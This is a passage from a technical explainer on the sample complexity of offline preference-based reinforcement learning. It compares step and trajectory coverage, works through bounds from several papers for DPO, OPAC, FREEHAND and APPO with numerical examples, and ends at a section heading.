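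Zhan and colleagues prove that good step coverage is not enough to learn from trajectory comparisons, even when the return is a sum of per-step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that it is enough, with an additional factor that grows only polynomially with H. The two results are consistent because they rely on different assumptions about the policy that produced the log.

### A log full of ties

The negative result, Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues, uses a task with one state and two actions. Every logged trajectory has action 1 at every step before the last two, then ends with actions (1, 2) or (2, 1). For now, each ending occurs half the time. Only the last two steps can earn points. Either action 1 earns one point at each of these steps and action 2 earns nothing, or the reverse.

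| Last two actions | Share of the log | Return if action 1 earns the points | Return if action 2 earns the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Every logged trajectory has a return of 1 in both cases, so each preference label is a coin flip, and collecting more labels does not help. Numerical scores for whole trajectories would not help either, since every score would be 1. Rewards recorded at each step would distinguish the two cases after a single trajectory. Zhan and colleagues believe this is the first theoretical separation between ordinary and preference-based offline reinforcement learning.

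The learner's data look the same in both cases, so it has to behave the same way in both. At each of the last two steps, the action it takes earns a point in exactly one case, so its expected values in the two cases add up to 2. The best policy earns 2 points in each case, or 4 in total, so the learner's two losses add up to 2 and at least one of them is 1 or more. Zhan and colleagues get a lower bound of 1/2 from Le Cam's method, a general technique for pairs of hypotheses that are hard to tell apart. The direct count gives 1 because the two cases here are impossible to tell apart from the data.

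This log has a step coverage of 2 and an infinite trajectory coverage, like the earlier log of "run, walk" and "walk, run". If (2, 1) makes up a share 1/C of the log and (1, 2) makes up the rest, the step coverage is C, for any C above 2. For C between 1 and 2, Zhan and colleagues add a second state in which the log contains only optimal actions, and the loss shrinks in proportion to C − 1. So for every C above 1 and every H of at least 2, some problem with step coverage of at most C forces a loss of at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1), however many comparisons the log contains.

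This is consistent with FREEHAND's guarantee because C_r is infinite here too. FREEHAND would keep both reward functions in its confidence set and achieve an expected return of 1, the same as the logged behaviour.

### How the sample size depends on coverage

Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 3 concerns logs that do contain the target's trajectory, but rarely. For trajectory coverage C, it gives a lower bound on the loss of order

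min(C − 1, √((C − 1)/N))

In their example with C of at least 2, each logged trajectory is "action 1 throughout" with probability 1/C and "action 2 throughout" otherwise. The return of "action 1 throughout" is either 0.5 + x or 0.5 − x, and every other trajectory returns 0.5. Only comparisons between the two different logged trajectories are informative. With C = 100 and x = 0.1, these make up about 2% of the log, and people choose the better trajectory in only 52.5% of them. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows like C/ε². With μ₁ as the reference, the number FREEHAND needs grows no faster than C/ε², so the two bounds have the same dependence on C and ε for large logs.

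However, action 1 has probability 1/C at each step of this log, so step coverage is also C. The example shows that the sample size must grow with coverage, but it doesn't show which kind of coverage matters, so the argument for trajectory coverage depends on the tied log.

### Why errors cannot hide in a Markov log

Jia and colleagues start from the error of a fitted reward function. Let f(s, a) be the true reward minus the fitted one at a single step, and let f(τ) be the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Fitting makes f(τ) small on logged trajectories. Their Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma shows what this implies for another policy π:

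E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ c H³ C_step E_log[f(τ)²]

Here C_step is the step coverage of π, and c is 7,425 in their proof. The lemma is surprising because the total error can be small even when the errors at single steps are large. An error of +1 at one step can cancel an error of −1 at another, and a new policy might combine the steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel.

The proof uses the Markov property. It splits each trajectory at the state s reached at step h into a prefix and a suffix, each with its own total error. If the logged policy is Markov, these two errors are independent given s. The whole trajectory's error is small only if the two errors nearly cancel, and independent errors can do this reliably only if each is nearly constant. So the prefix error must nearly always be close to a number b(s) that depends only on the state, and the suffix error must nearly always be close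 to −b(s).

Some states may violate this, but the logged policy rarely visits them. A prefix or suffix is unstable if, for every number, its error differs from that number by more than η at least a third of the time. If a state has an unstable suffix, at least a third of the logged trajectories through it have a total error above η. So if a fraction L of all logged trajectories have errors that large, at most a fraction 3L of them pass through such a state at any step. The same holds for unstable prefixes.

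Stability also restricts the errors of single steps. Suppose the agent moves from state s to s′. The prefix ending at s contributes an error of about b(s), and the suffix starting at s′ contributes about −b(s′). The error of the step between them must therefore be close to b(s′) − b(s), or the whole trajectory would have a large error. For example, the fitted reward might give a robot a point for entering a corridor, while the true reward gives the point for leaving. Here b is −1 inside the corridor and 0 outside. The two rewards disagree at both steps, but the errors cancel over every trajectory that enters and leaves.

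The proof switches from the logging policy to π only at this point. Any move from s to s′ by action a is at most C_step times as likely under π as in the log, because the dynamics are the same. Moves that break the pattern are rare in the log, so they are rare under π too. One could occur at any of the H steps, which gives the first factor of H.

If no such move occurs, the step errors are within 5η of b(s₂) − b(s₁), b(s₃) − b(s₂) and so on. These differences sum to zero because the intermediate terms cancel and b is zero at both ends of the episode. The total error is therefore at most 5Hη, and squaring it gives the other two factors of H.

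The learner may therefore never find out which step earned the reward, but it can still predict the returns of policies whose individual steps the log covers.

### From H³ to H

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplified the proof and improved the dependence on H. Their paper presents an algorithm that trains language models from one score per answer. Ren and Xie state the improved lemma as

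(E_π[f(τ)])² ≤ H C_step E_log[f(τ)²]

This limits the average error rather than the average squared error, but a comparison of two policies' expected values needs only the average.

One can derive the improved bound by first shifting the error to average zero over the log, which is allowed because comparisons depend only on differences. Let A_h(s, a) be how much taking action a in state s at step h raises the expected error over the rest of the episode, compared with letting the logged policy choose. In the log, A_h averages zero given any earlier history, so the contributions of different steps are uncorrelated. Their mean squares sum to at most E_log[f(τ)²], and the difference is due to randomness in the dynamics.

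Under π, the expected error is the sum of the averages of A_h over the states and actions that π reaches. Each average is at most √(C_step E_log[A_h²]), so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the H terms sum to at most √(H C_step E_log[f(τ)²]), which proves the lemma. The derivation also needs a Markov log, because otherwise A_h would depend on the history as well as on the state and action, and step coverage does not bound ratios between histories.

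For 50 steps with a ratio of 2 at each, the different factors are:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Trajectory coverage, 2⁵⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 7,425 × H³ × step coverage | 1.9 × 10⁹ |
| H³ × step coverage | 250,000 |
| H × step coverage | 100 |

The number of comparisons grows in proportion to these factors. With its constant included, the original lemma gives a better bound than trajectory coverage only for episodes of at least 29 steps. The improved lemma does so for episodes of at least three steps.

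The remaining factor of H is necessary. In the 50-step coin-toss log, suppose the fitted reward is 0.1 too high for running and 0.1 too low for walking. On logged trajectories these errors partly cancel, and the total error has a root mean square of 0.71. For a policy that always runs, the total error is 5. The squared ratio of the two is 50, which equals H.

### The bound for preferences

Jia and colleagues' Theorem 4 applies the lemma to comparisons. Both trajectories in each pair come from the same Markov policy, people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner fits a reward function by maximum likelihood from a class of M candidates that contains the truth. For any two policies π and π′, let τ and τ′ be trajectories drawn from them. With high probability, the average absolute error in the predicted difference between their returns is at most

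c H^(3/2) r_max e^(2r_max) √(C_step log(M/δ) / N)

where C_step is the larger of the two policies' step coverages. (The printed theorem counts candidate policies where its proof counts candidate reward functions.)

The lemma applies to single trajectories, so the proof joins the two trajectories of a pair into one episode of 2H steps and reverses the sign of the errors in the second half. The total error over this episode equals the error in the difference between the two trajectories' returns. The policy that follows π in the first half and π′ in the second is still Markov, and its step coverage is the larger of those of π and π′.

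If π is the best policy under the fitted reward and π′ is the optimal policy, then π has at least as high an expected return as π′ under the fitted reward. The true loss from using π instead of π′ is therefore at most the fitted reward's error in the difference between their expected returns.

### Where the two results part ways

Jia and colleagues assume that a Markov policy produced the log, while Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories. This difference reconciles the theorems, because no Markov policy can produce the tied log.

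The task has only one state, so a Markov policy cannot base its last action on the one before. In the tied log, the last action is always the opposite of the one before. If action 1 earns the points but the learner's estimate assigns them to action 2, the estimate's error is +1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. Just before the last step, the prefix error is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, which is the most it can vary, and the last step always cancels it. This cannot happen in a Markov log, because there the last action is independent of the earlier ones.

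A Markov policy that takes each action half the time at each of the last two steps has the same step coverage, but it produces all four action pairs equally often. One in eight comparisons is between (1, 1) and (2, 2), whose returns differ by 2 points, and people choose the better one 88% of the time. Half of the comparisons are between one of these pairs and either (1, 2) or (2, 1), and people choose the better one 73% of the time. Thirty-seven random comparisons are enough to identify the true reward function with 99% probability.

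Logs can also fall between these two. Let q be the share of logged trajectories that repeat an action in the last two steps, split equally between (1, 1) and (2, 2), with the mixed pairs also equally common. If the target policy takes action 1 throughout and the reward class consists of sums of per-step rewards, the measures of coverage are:

| Share of repeats, q | Step coverage | Trajectory coverage | C_r² |
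|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Markov) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 200 | 50 |
| 0 (tied log) | 2 | infinite | infinite |

Step coverage is the same for the Markov log and the log with 1% repeats, although the latter needs 50 times as many comparisons. Step coverage is therefore an unreliable measure of how much can be learned from a non-Markov log.

Such logs can arise without anyone designing them. If one version of a robot's software always does (1, 2) and another always does (2, 1), each version follows a Markov policy, but the pooled log is the tied one. A hospital that gives every patient exactly one dose, on either Monday or Tuesday, would learn nothing from comparing its patients about whether two doses are better than none. (This assumes that the effects of doses add up and are the same on both days.)

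Pooling does no harm in principle if one of the policies covers the target by itself. If that policy supplied a fifth of the trajectories, one comparison in 25 is between two of its trajectories, and the lemma applies to those comparisons.

An assumption about the rewards does not by itself remove the need for trajectory coverage. Zhan and colleagues say this coverage is essential only "without additional assumptions, such as on the reward structure", but their tied log already has per-step rewards. The positive result needs both additive rewards and a Markov log.

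### Limits of the positive result

The assumption that rewards add up over the steps is as important as the assumption that the policy is Markov. Without it, a fitted function can be wrong about a single rare trajectory, and the ratio of squared errors in the lemma can then be as large as trajectory coverage. The proof cannot begin in this case because an error that belongs to the whole trajectory cannot be divided into a prefix and a suffix. Ren and Xie show that some other ways of combining per-step rewards into a return, such as the all-success return, also require exponentially many trajectories.

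Theorem 4 also requires good step coverage of every policy the learner might pick, because the learner is not pessimistic. The coin-toss log in a room with one state meets this condition because every policy has a step coverage of at most 2.

The condition is harder to meet when mistakes have lasting effects. Suppose the coffee robot chooses between walking and running by coin toss for 20 steps. The cup stays full through each step with probability 0.7, so it is still full at the start of the last step in about one trajectory in 900. A policy that always walks reaches that step with a full cup every time. Its step coverage is about 1,750, far below its trajectory coverage of about a million, but both grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

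FREEHAND, which is pessimistic, avoids this condition. Suppose both trajectories in each pair come from the same Markov policy, that policy also serves as FREEHAND's reference, and every candidate reward is a sum of per-step rewards. Applying the derivation of the improved lemma to C_r then gives

C_r² ≤ H C_step / 2

where C_step refers to the target policy alone. (The 2 appears because the difference between two independent trajectories has twice the variance of one.) In the ten-step room this allows a C_r² of 10, and the actual value is 5. With 50 steps and a step coverage of 2, C_r² is at most 50.

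On Markov logs with additive rewards, Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 1 already gives a guarantee based on step coverage of a single target. This guarantee follows from combining the two lines of work and requires no change to FREEHAND. Jia and colleagues prove a single-target guarantee for numerical returns, and Ren and Xie prove one for preferences with OPAC.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Its goal is a high expected return with a penalty for departing from the policy π_ref that produced the log:

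E_π[R(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))]

Here π(τ) is the product of the probabilities that π gives to the actions in τ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the dynamics are deterministic, the best policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to π_ref(τ) e^(R(τ)/β). The return R(τ) then equals β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) plus a constant, which cancels when two trajectories are compared. DPO therefore uses this log ratio as the return in the Bradley-Terry model and picks the policy that makes the observed labels most probable.

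Deterministic dynamics matter because no policy can control random transitions. In the coffee task, the formula would give runs without a spill a probability above 40%, which is the most the robot can achieve.

For Markov policies, the log ratio is a sum with one term per step, so the lemma applies to its errors. Jia and colleagues' Theorem 5 bounds DPO's loss, measured by the penalised objective, by

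c H^(3/2) r_max e^(2r_max) √(C_Π log(|Π|/δ) / N)

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and C_Π is the largest step coverage among them. The theorem assumes that the best policy is one of the candidates. Like Theorem 4, it needs good coverage of all of them.

The theorem also assumes that the log ratio stays between −r_max/β and r_max/β for every candidate policy and trajectory. With deterministic dynamics, this caps trajectory coverage at e^(r_max/β), so the theorem still requires bounded trajectory coverage even though the term doesn't appear in the bound. For a return range of 5, the cap is 148 when β = 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ when β = 0.1. For a 50-step task with a step coverage of 2, Theorem 5 has a factor of 250,000 before constants. The step-based analysis therefore improves on one based on trajectory coverage when the penalty is weak, but it is already worse at β = 1.

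### When the state contains the history

Any log becomes Markov if the state includes enough of the past. In the tied log, adding the previous action to the state is enough. But then the log has no example of action 1 in the state "the previous action was 1", so step coverage is infinite for a policy that takes action 1 twice. If the state includes the whole history, the last state and action together are the whole trajectory, so step coverage equals trajectory coverage.

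Text generation is the most important case of this kind. Yuan and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) produced so far. If the logged policy gives each of the target's 50 tokens a probability of 1/2, step coverage is 2 at the first token, 4 at the next and 2⁵⁰ at the last. The lemma still holds but is useless, because it multiplies 2⁵⁰ by H.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage when DPO trains a language model token by token, which is how DPO is most often used. They expect step coverage to help in tasks such as robotics, where a state can record where the robot is without recording how it got there.

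## OPAC: the price of one judgement per trajectory

If a Markov policy produced the log and returns add up over the steps, good step coverage of the target policy is enough. Ren and Xie give an algorithm for this case called OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic). Unlike FREEHAND-transition, it does not estimate the dynamics. It learns a critic, a function that predicts how much reward will follow each action, and uses the critic to improve a policy (the actor) in small steps.

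In the basic version, each logged trajectory comes with one numerical score instead of a comparison. The score can be noisy, but its average must equal the true return. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so returns and scores lie between 0 and H. Jia and colleagues had already shown that recording only a total per trajectory, rather than a reward at every step, increases the amount of data needed by at most a polynomial factor in H. Ren and Xie try to find the exact factor.

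### One round of the algorithm

The action value Q_h(s, a) of a policy is like the optimal action value Q*, except that after action a the agent follows the policy instead of acting optimally. Action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + average of Q_{h+1} over the next state and the policy's next action

For a coffee robot that always runs and still has a full cup, the value is 2 at step 3, 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 at step 2, and 2 + 0.4 × 2.8 = 3.12 at step 1.

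OPAC starts from a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, and repeats two steps K times.

1. Evaluate: choose a critic f and a per-step reward function r that together minimise (lead) + β × (Bellman error) + β × (label error).
2. Improve: in every state, multiply the probability of each action a by e^(f(s, a)/η), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

To calculate the lead, OPAC subtracts the critic's value for the logged action from its value for the policy's action at each logged state, then adds up the differences over each trajectory. With an exact critic, the average of these sums is the policy's true lead over the logged behaviour. FREEHAND uses this same quantity when the logged behaviour is its reference. The Bellman error measures how badly f violates the Bellman equation when r replaces the true reward. The label error is the mean squared difference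 between the scores and the totals of r.

Minimising the lead makes the evaluation pessimistic, while the other two terms keep it consistent with the log. Suppose there is only one step, β is 100 and the log is large enough that noise doesn't matter. The evaluation then lowers the value of the policy's action by 0.01 if half of the logged trajectories contain that action, and by 0.49 if only one in 50 does.

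Step 2 updates the policy with exponential weights, a standard method. The policy changes slowly because each evaluation lowers the ratings of whatever the current policy does, so a policy that jumped straight to the highest-rated action could swing back and forth. For a ten-step task with two actions, the analysis requires about 3,500 rounds to bring the loss from this update below 1 point. The matching η is 250, so if the critic rates one action a point higher than the other, the odds of choosing it rise by only 0.4% per round. After training, the agent picks one of the K policies at random and follows it for the whole episode.

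*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* had earlier framed a similar loop as a game between a policy and a model.

### Why the critic class must be complete

The Bellman error is hard to estimate because each logged transition shows only one of the possible next states. If the always-running robot has a full cup at step 2, the target (the reward plus the next value) is 4 when the cup stays full and 2 when it spills. The correct value, 2.8, has a mean squared error of 0.96 against these targets. A critic that valued full and spilled cups equally at step 3 would have no such error at step 2, so choosing a critic by plain squared error would favour it.

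OPAC therefore subtracts the smallest squared error that any critic in the class achieves against the same targets. For the correct critic, this minimum is also 0.96, so the difference is zero.

The correction works only if the class contains the function on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, or something close to it. Completeness is the assumption that this holds for every candidate policy, reward function and critic. Adding functions to the class can break completeness, though not realizability, because each added critic creates new right-hand sides that must also belong to the class. FREEHAND-transition needs only realizability, but for the dynamics as well as the reward.

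### Upper and lower bounds for scores

Theorem 1 of Ren and Xie bounds OPAC's loss relative to the optimal policy. If the assumptions hold exactly and there are at least as many rounds as trajectories, the number of trajectories needed is of order

H⁴ C_step / ε²

where C_step is the step coverage of the optimal policy alone. Theorem 2 proves that every method needs at least order H⁴/ε² trajectories on some problem with step coverage of at most 2. For logs that record a reward at every step, Ren and Xie cite a 2021 lower bound of order H³/ε². They attribute the additional factor of H to the compression of H rewards into a single label.

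The hard problem behind Theorem 2 is a chain of H steps, with one state and two actions at each step. One action has reward (1 + Δ)/2 and the other has reward (1 − Δ)/2, and the better action can differ from step to step. The logged agent chose between them uniformly at random at every step. Each trajectory's score is either 0 or H, with probabilities that make its average equal to the trajectory's return.

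A learner can find the better of two actions at one step by comparing the average scores of the trajectories that took each action there. The true difference between these averages is Δ. With H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, a standard error of 0.05 makes the better action reasonably clear. The number of trajectories needed to reach that standard error depends on what the log records. The table assumes that each step's reward is a separate random draw of 0 or 1.

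| What the log records | Trajectories for a standard error of 0.05 | Growth for a total loss of ε |
|---|---|---|
| The ten rewards separately | 400 | H²/ε² |
| Their sum | 4,000 | H³/ε² |
| A score of 0 or 10 with the same average | 40,000 | H⁴/ε² |

Adding up the rewards multiplies the data needed by H, because noise from the other nine steps obscures the effect of one action. The all-or-nothing score multiplies it by H again, because its variance is about ten times that of the sum. So compression accounts for only half of the gap on this chain (in powers of H), and very noisy scores account for the rest. With step-by-step rewards, H²/ε² is enough here, so the H³/ε² figure must come from other problems. Comparing H⁴ with H³ therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having one label per trajectory.

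### What the logarithms hide

The proof of Theorem 1 splits OPAC's loss into parts. Pessimism limits one part because the true reward and a nearly exact critic were available in every evaluation, so the chosen pair can't overestimate the policy's lead by much. Exponential weights limit the loss from the policy updates. The remaining parts come from errors in the reward function and the Bellman equation.

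For the reward function, the improved Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma converts errors on logged trajectories into errors on the target's trajectories. With M_r candidate reward functions, this part requires order

H³ C_step log M_r / ε²

trajectories. The Bellman part requires order H⁴ C_step / ε², times the logarithm of the number of combinations of policy, reward function and critic. It would remain even if the log recorded every reward. With a small reward class, then, the H⁴ in the upper bound does not come from the labels at all.

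In the hard chain, the reward class has at least e^(H/8) members, so log M_r is at least H/8. The reward part then grows like H⁴, in line with the lower bound, but the Bellman part grows like H⁵. Ren and Xie correctly describe their bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but one of those logarithms is proportional to H.

The number of policies can matter more. After K rounds, the policy depends on the sum of up to K critics, and a class of M critics can produce as many as M^K different sums, so the logarithm of the number of policies can be as large as K log M. Since the theorem requires at least as many rounds as trajectories, the bound may never shrink as trajectories are added. Linear critics avoid this because a sum of linear functions is another linear function with the same number of weights. For a general class, one can balance the two errors by running fewer rounds, but the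 number of trajectories then grows like H⁸ C_step log M / ε⁴. FREEHAND's guarantee does not depend on the number of policies.

OPAC also needs a suitable β. The best choice depends on how well the log covers the target policy, and the learner doesn't know this coverage. If β is chosen without regard to coverage, the analysis requires a number of trajectories proportional to C_step² instead of C_step. FREEHAND's slack doesn't depend on coverage.

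### From scores to comparisons

For comparisons, OPAC changes only the label error, which becomes the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model. Minimising this error alone would give the usual maximum likelihood fit. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in return multiplied by a constant γ that measures how decisive they are. The critic learns from all 2N trajectories in the log.

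Theorem 3 then requires a number of comparisons of order

(1 + 1/α) × (H⁴ C_step + c H C_step) / ε²

Ren and Xie say that this preserves the leading dependence on H and coverage "up to preference model constants", meaning α and c. They treat the preference model as fixed and define both constants in an appendix. The definition of α is equivalent to

1/α = 2 (2 + e^(γH) + e^(−γH)) / γ²

which is exponential in H for any fixed γ. With γ = 1, it is about 300 for five steps, 44,000 for ten and 970 million for twenty. The other constant, c, grows only in proportion to γH. So Theorem 3 has the H⁴ rate of Theorem 1 only if one ignores a factor that soon becomes much larger than H⁴.

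When γ = 1, 1/α = 2κ, where κ is the link constant for returns between 0 and H. The bound depends on κ rather than κ² because the proof works with log-likelihoods directly, as in the sharper argument for FREEHAND.

Assuming that people are less decisive, which means a smaller γ, does not restore the H⁴ rate. Setting γ = 1/H removes the exponential, but 1/α is still about 10H² because of the division by γ². The smallest value of 1/α over all γ is about 4.5H², so Theorem 3 always requires at least order H⁶ C_step / ε² comparisons.

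Part of this cost comes from using one weight β for two different losses. If the Bellman error and the label error have separate weights, the same proof gives

H⁴ C_step / ε² + c H C_step log M_r / (α ε²)

again leaving out the logarithm in the Bellman part. The exponential constant now multiplies cH instead of H⁴, and for γ = 1/H it does no harm beyond log M_r. FREEHAND-transition has similar terms on a Markov log with additive rewards: order H⁴ C_step for the dynamics and H C_step κ for the reward, with the sharper argument. OPAC's advantage over FREEHAND-transition is therefore not a better rate. It needs no model of the dynamics, and it replaces a search over all policies and confidence sets with a sequence of smaller problems. (Each evaluation can still be hard to solve exactly with neural networks, and Ren and Xie report no experiments.)

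The worst-case constant can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it runs and 0 for each step it walks, and the logged robot chose between the two by coin toss at each of 50 steps. Two returns could differ by 50 points, where the sigmoid is practically flat, but about 24% of pairs differ by at most one point, and comparisons of those pairs are informative.

The lower bound in Theorem 2 applies only to numerical scores. Ren and Xie do not prove one for comparisons, so their results leave open whether the H⁴ term is necessary there.

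### When every step must succeed

Under the all-success objective, a trajectory that gets 19 of 20 steps right has zero value, whereas so far it has been worth nearly as much as a perfect one. One wrong step makes the whole trajectory a failure, just as one wrong line invalidates a proof.

Theorem 5 of Ren and Xie shows that such an objective can require on the order of 2^H trajectories. The problem resembles a combination lock with H steps and two actions at each step, exactly one of which is right. The logged agent again chose actions uniformly at random, and the step coverage of the optimal policy is 2.

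With 20 steps there are about a million possible sequences. A log of 10,000 trajectories has less than a 1% chance of containing the right one. If the right sequence is missing, every score is 0, and the log rules out at most 10,000 sequences.

Ren and Xie prove that the worst-case expected loss is at least (1 − N × 2^(1−H))/4. A direct count gives a stronger bound. If all sequences are equally likely to be right, the learner finds the right one in the log with probability at most N/2^H, and guessing when it isn't there adds 1/2^H. So the expected loss is at least 1 − (N + 1)/2^H, which is about 0.99 in this example.

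As with the tied log, comparisons would not help, but a single trajectory with step-by-step rewards would solve the problem. The reward is 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, so each reward shows which of the two actions was right at that step.

Zhan and colleagues' guarantee for FREEHAND, which allows any bounded function of the whole trajectory as the return, still holds here, but it requires exponentially many comparisons, as Theorem 5 implies it must. FREEHAND can use a class of all-success functions. Twenty steps give 2²⁰ candidates, whose logarithm is only 13.9, and returns between 0 and 1 give a link constant of about 5. The exponential growth comes from coverage. The logged behaviour produces the target's only trajectory with probability 1/2^H, so trajectory coverage is 2^H. With the logged behaviour as the reference, C_r² is 2^(H−2), or 262,144 for 20 steps.

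The same objective is easy when the log comes from a more skilful agent. If the logged agent took the right action 90% of the time at each step, about 12% of its trajectories would succeed. Trajectory coverage would be 8.2 and C_r² about 3.6. Since one success reveals the whole sequence, 50 scored trajectories would almost certainly be enough. Step coverage barely reflects the improvement, falling only from 2 to 1.1.

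### Two coefficients for other objectives

Ren and Xie also look for objectives between the sum, which is learnable, and all-success, which in general is not. They consider returns that one can build backwards from the last step:

return from step h = a(r_h) × (return from step h + 1) + b(r_h)

The sum has a = 1 and b = r_h, and all-success has a = r_h and b = 0. The later return has to enter linearly so that a critic can replace it with its average. The largest reward in the episode, for example, does not meet this condition. If the current reward is 1 and the later maximum is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the overall maximum averages 1.5, but replacing the later maximum with its average gives max(1, 1) = 1.

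Two coefficients then measure how much information about the individual steps is lost. The reward process coefficient concerns the labels. For two candidate reward functions r and r′, let R_r(τ) and R_r′(τ) be the returns they assign to a trajectory. The coefficient is

ρ = the largest value, over all pairs r and r′, of Σ_h E_log[(r_h − r′_h)²] / E_log[(R_r(τ) − R_r′(τ))²]

Ren and Xie write κ for ρ, but κ already denotes the link constant here. A large ρ means that some pair of reward functions differs a lot at individual steps but hardly at all in the returns of logged trajectories. In the combination lock with a coin-toss log, two sequences that differ at every step give different returns on only two of the 2^H trajectories, so ρ is at least H × 2^(H−1), or about 10 million for 20 steps.

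The Bellman inverse coefficient, χ, concerns planning. It has the same numerator, but its denominator compares the right-hand sides of the two Bellman equations, and its maximum also runs over policies and critics. For the sum, χ is 1 because the later value is the same in both right-hand sides and cancels. For all-success, a difference in the current reward is multiplied by the chance that all later steps succeed. If the critics' values for that chance are at least v, χ is at most 1/v². With 19 steps to go, this bound is 55 if each step succeeds 90% of the time and about 275 billion if each succeeds half the time.

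Theorem 6 gives a version of OPAC for these objectives. Up to logarithms, it needs order

V⁴ L² (ρ H² C_step + χ H⁴) / ε²

trajectories, where V is the largest possible return and L limits how fast a and b change with the reward. It also requires a to stay between 0 and 1, so that later returns are never magnified.

| Objective | Does Theorem 6 apply? |
|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | Yes |
| All-success | Within the framework, but ρ and χ can be exponential in H |
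| Sum that stops at the first reward of 0 or less | No, because a jumps from 1 to 0 |
| e^(λ × sum), used to model attitudes to risk | Only if λ times each reward is never positive, and the cost can still be exponential |
| Largest single reward | No, because the later return does not enter linearly |

When the objective stops at the first failure, a single label per trajectory can hide whether a failure occurred. Rewards of 1, 1 and −1 give a return of 1, whatever rewards follow. Ten rewards of 0.1 give the same return without a failure.

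Small coefficients are sufficient for an objective to be learnable, but not necessary. For sums, ρ is infinite if the class contains the two corridor rewards from the earlier example, whose totals are the same for every trajectory that enters and leaves. OPAC can still learn sums because Ren and Xie handle them with the trajectory lemma instead of ρ. Even with ρ set to 1, Theorem 6 would require order H⁸/ε² trajectories for a sum, compared with H⁴/ε² in Theorem 1.

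The skilful log for the combination lock is a more extreme case, with ρ about 10¹⁹, because two wrong sequences that the agent almost never tried are nearly impossible to tell apart. The learner doesn't have to distinguish them, since a single success rules out both.

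## APPO and MCP: pessimism that can be computed

FREEHAND's guarantees assume that the learner can complete the last step, finding the policy with the best worst-case lead. In the three-route example this took a short calculation, because only three returns could vary. If the reward functions are neural networks, the confidence set contains every setting of the weights whose log-likelihood is above a cut-off. This set has no simple shape and may consist of many separate pieces. Finding the worst reward function in it is hard even for one fixed policy, and the answer can change whenever the policy changes.

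Linear rewards with known dynamics are an exception, because standard methods can find the worst case. The log-likelihood is a concave function of the weights, so the confidence set is convex, and a policy's lead is linear in the weights. Unknown dynamics make even small problems hard. The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities, so expected returns are not linear in those probabilities. The learner also can't work backwards from the last step, choosing the worst probabilities for each state separately, because all states at a step share one likelihood cut-off. More pessimism about one state therefore leaves less room for pessimism about another.

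### From a constraint to a penalty

Zhan and colleagues suggest a version for practical use, which turns the likelihood constraint into part of the objective with a Lagrange multiplier β. For a given policy, the reward function then minimises

(lead of the policy under r) + β × (best log-likelihood − log-likelihood of r − ζ)

where ζ is the slack. One can alternate small gradient steps. The policy moves to increase its lead, the reward function moves to decrease the whole expression, and β rises when the reward function is outside the confidence set and falls when it is inside.

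The right β depends on the policy. In the three-route example with a slack of 2, it is 0.11 for route A and 0.75 for route C. One more unit of slack would lower C's worst-case lead much more than A's, because the log has 100 comparisons of A with B but only two that involve C. Using 0.75 for both would lower A's lead only to 0.92, whereas its worst case in the confidence set is 0.55. The algorithm therefore has to keep adjusting β as the policy changes. With neural networks, these alternating updates may never converge, and even the best β may not reproduce the constrained minimum.

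### APPO's game between policy and reward

APPO (adversarial preference-based policy optimization) does without the changing multiplier. Kang and Oh, who present it in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), treat planning as a game in which the policy moves first and a reward model responds. The response to a policy is the reward function that minimises

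(lead of the policy under r) + λ × (distance between r and r̂)

where r̂ is the maximum likelihood fit and λ is a fixed weight. The policy tries to maximise its lead under that response.

Kang and Oh point out that using the gap in average log-likelihood as the distance, with λ = 1, gives no guarantee because the multiplier is missing. Suppose the dataset contains unlimited comparisons of A with B, and people preferred A in 73% of them. Lowering A's lead by one point reduces the average log-likelihood by less than 1, since the slope of log σ never exceeds 1. The response to a policy that takes A therefore lowers A's lead from 0.99 to −3, the lowest value the class allows. This adds 1.66 to the penalty but takes 3.99 off the lead, so the learner picks B, and more data doesn't correct the mistake. A larger weight helps, but it has to keep growing with the dataset. At a fixed weight of 10, A's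 lead would settle at 0.53 however many comparisons there were.

APPO instead measures distance by the average absolute difference

E |[r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)] − [r̂(τ₀) − r̂(τ₁)]|

over pairs of logged trajectories. These pairs don't need labels. Unlike a smooth penalty, an absolute value has a kink at zero, so even a tiny departure from r̂ has a cost in proportion to its size. A fixed weight can therefore keep the response at r̂ exactly.

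Suppose 50% of logged trips follow route A, 49% follow B and 1% follow C, and the fitted returns are 0.98, 0 and 3. Lowering C's return by one point takes 0.99 off the lead of a policy that always takes C, and adds 0.0198 to the average absolute difference, because about 2% of pairs contain C exactly once. With λ = 10, the penalty for this change is only about 0.2, so the response lowers C's return to zero. If a policy takes C at most about 21% of the time and A otherwise, the penalty outweighs the reduction in its lead, so the response leaves C's return unchanged and the policy keeps its full fitted value.

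λ limits how far a policy can depart from the logged data, and the limit is the same with 200 comparisons as with 2 million. But FREEHAND's worst-case estimate of C improves as favourable comparisons accumulate.

### From rewards to action values

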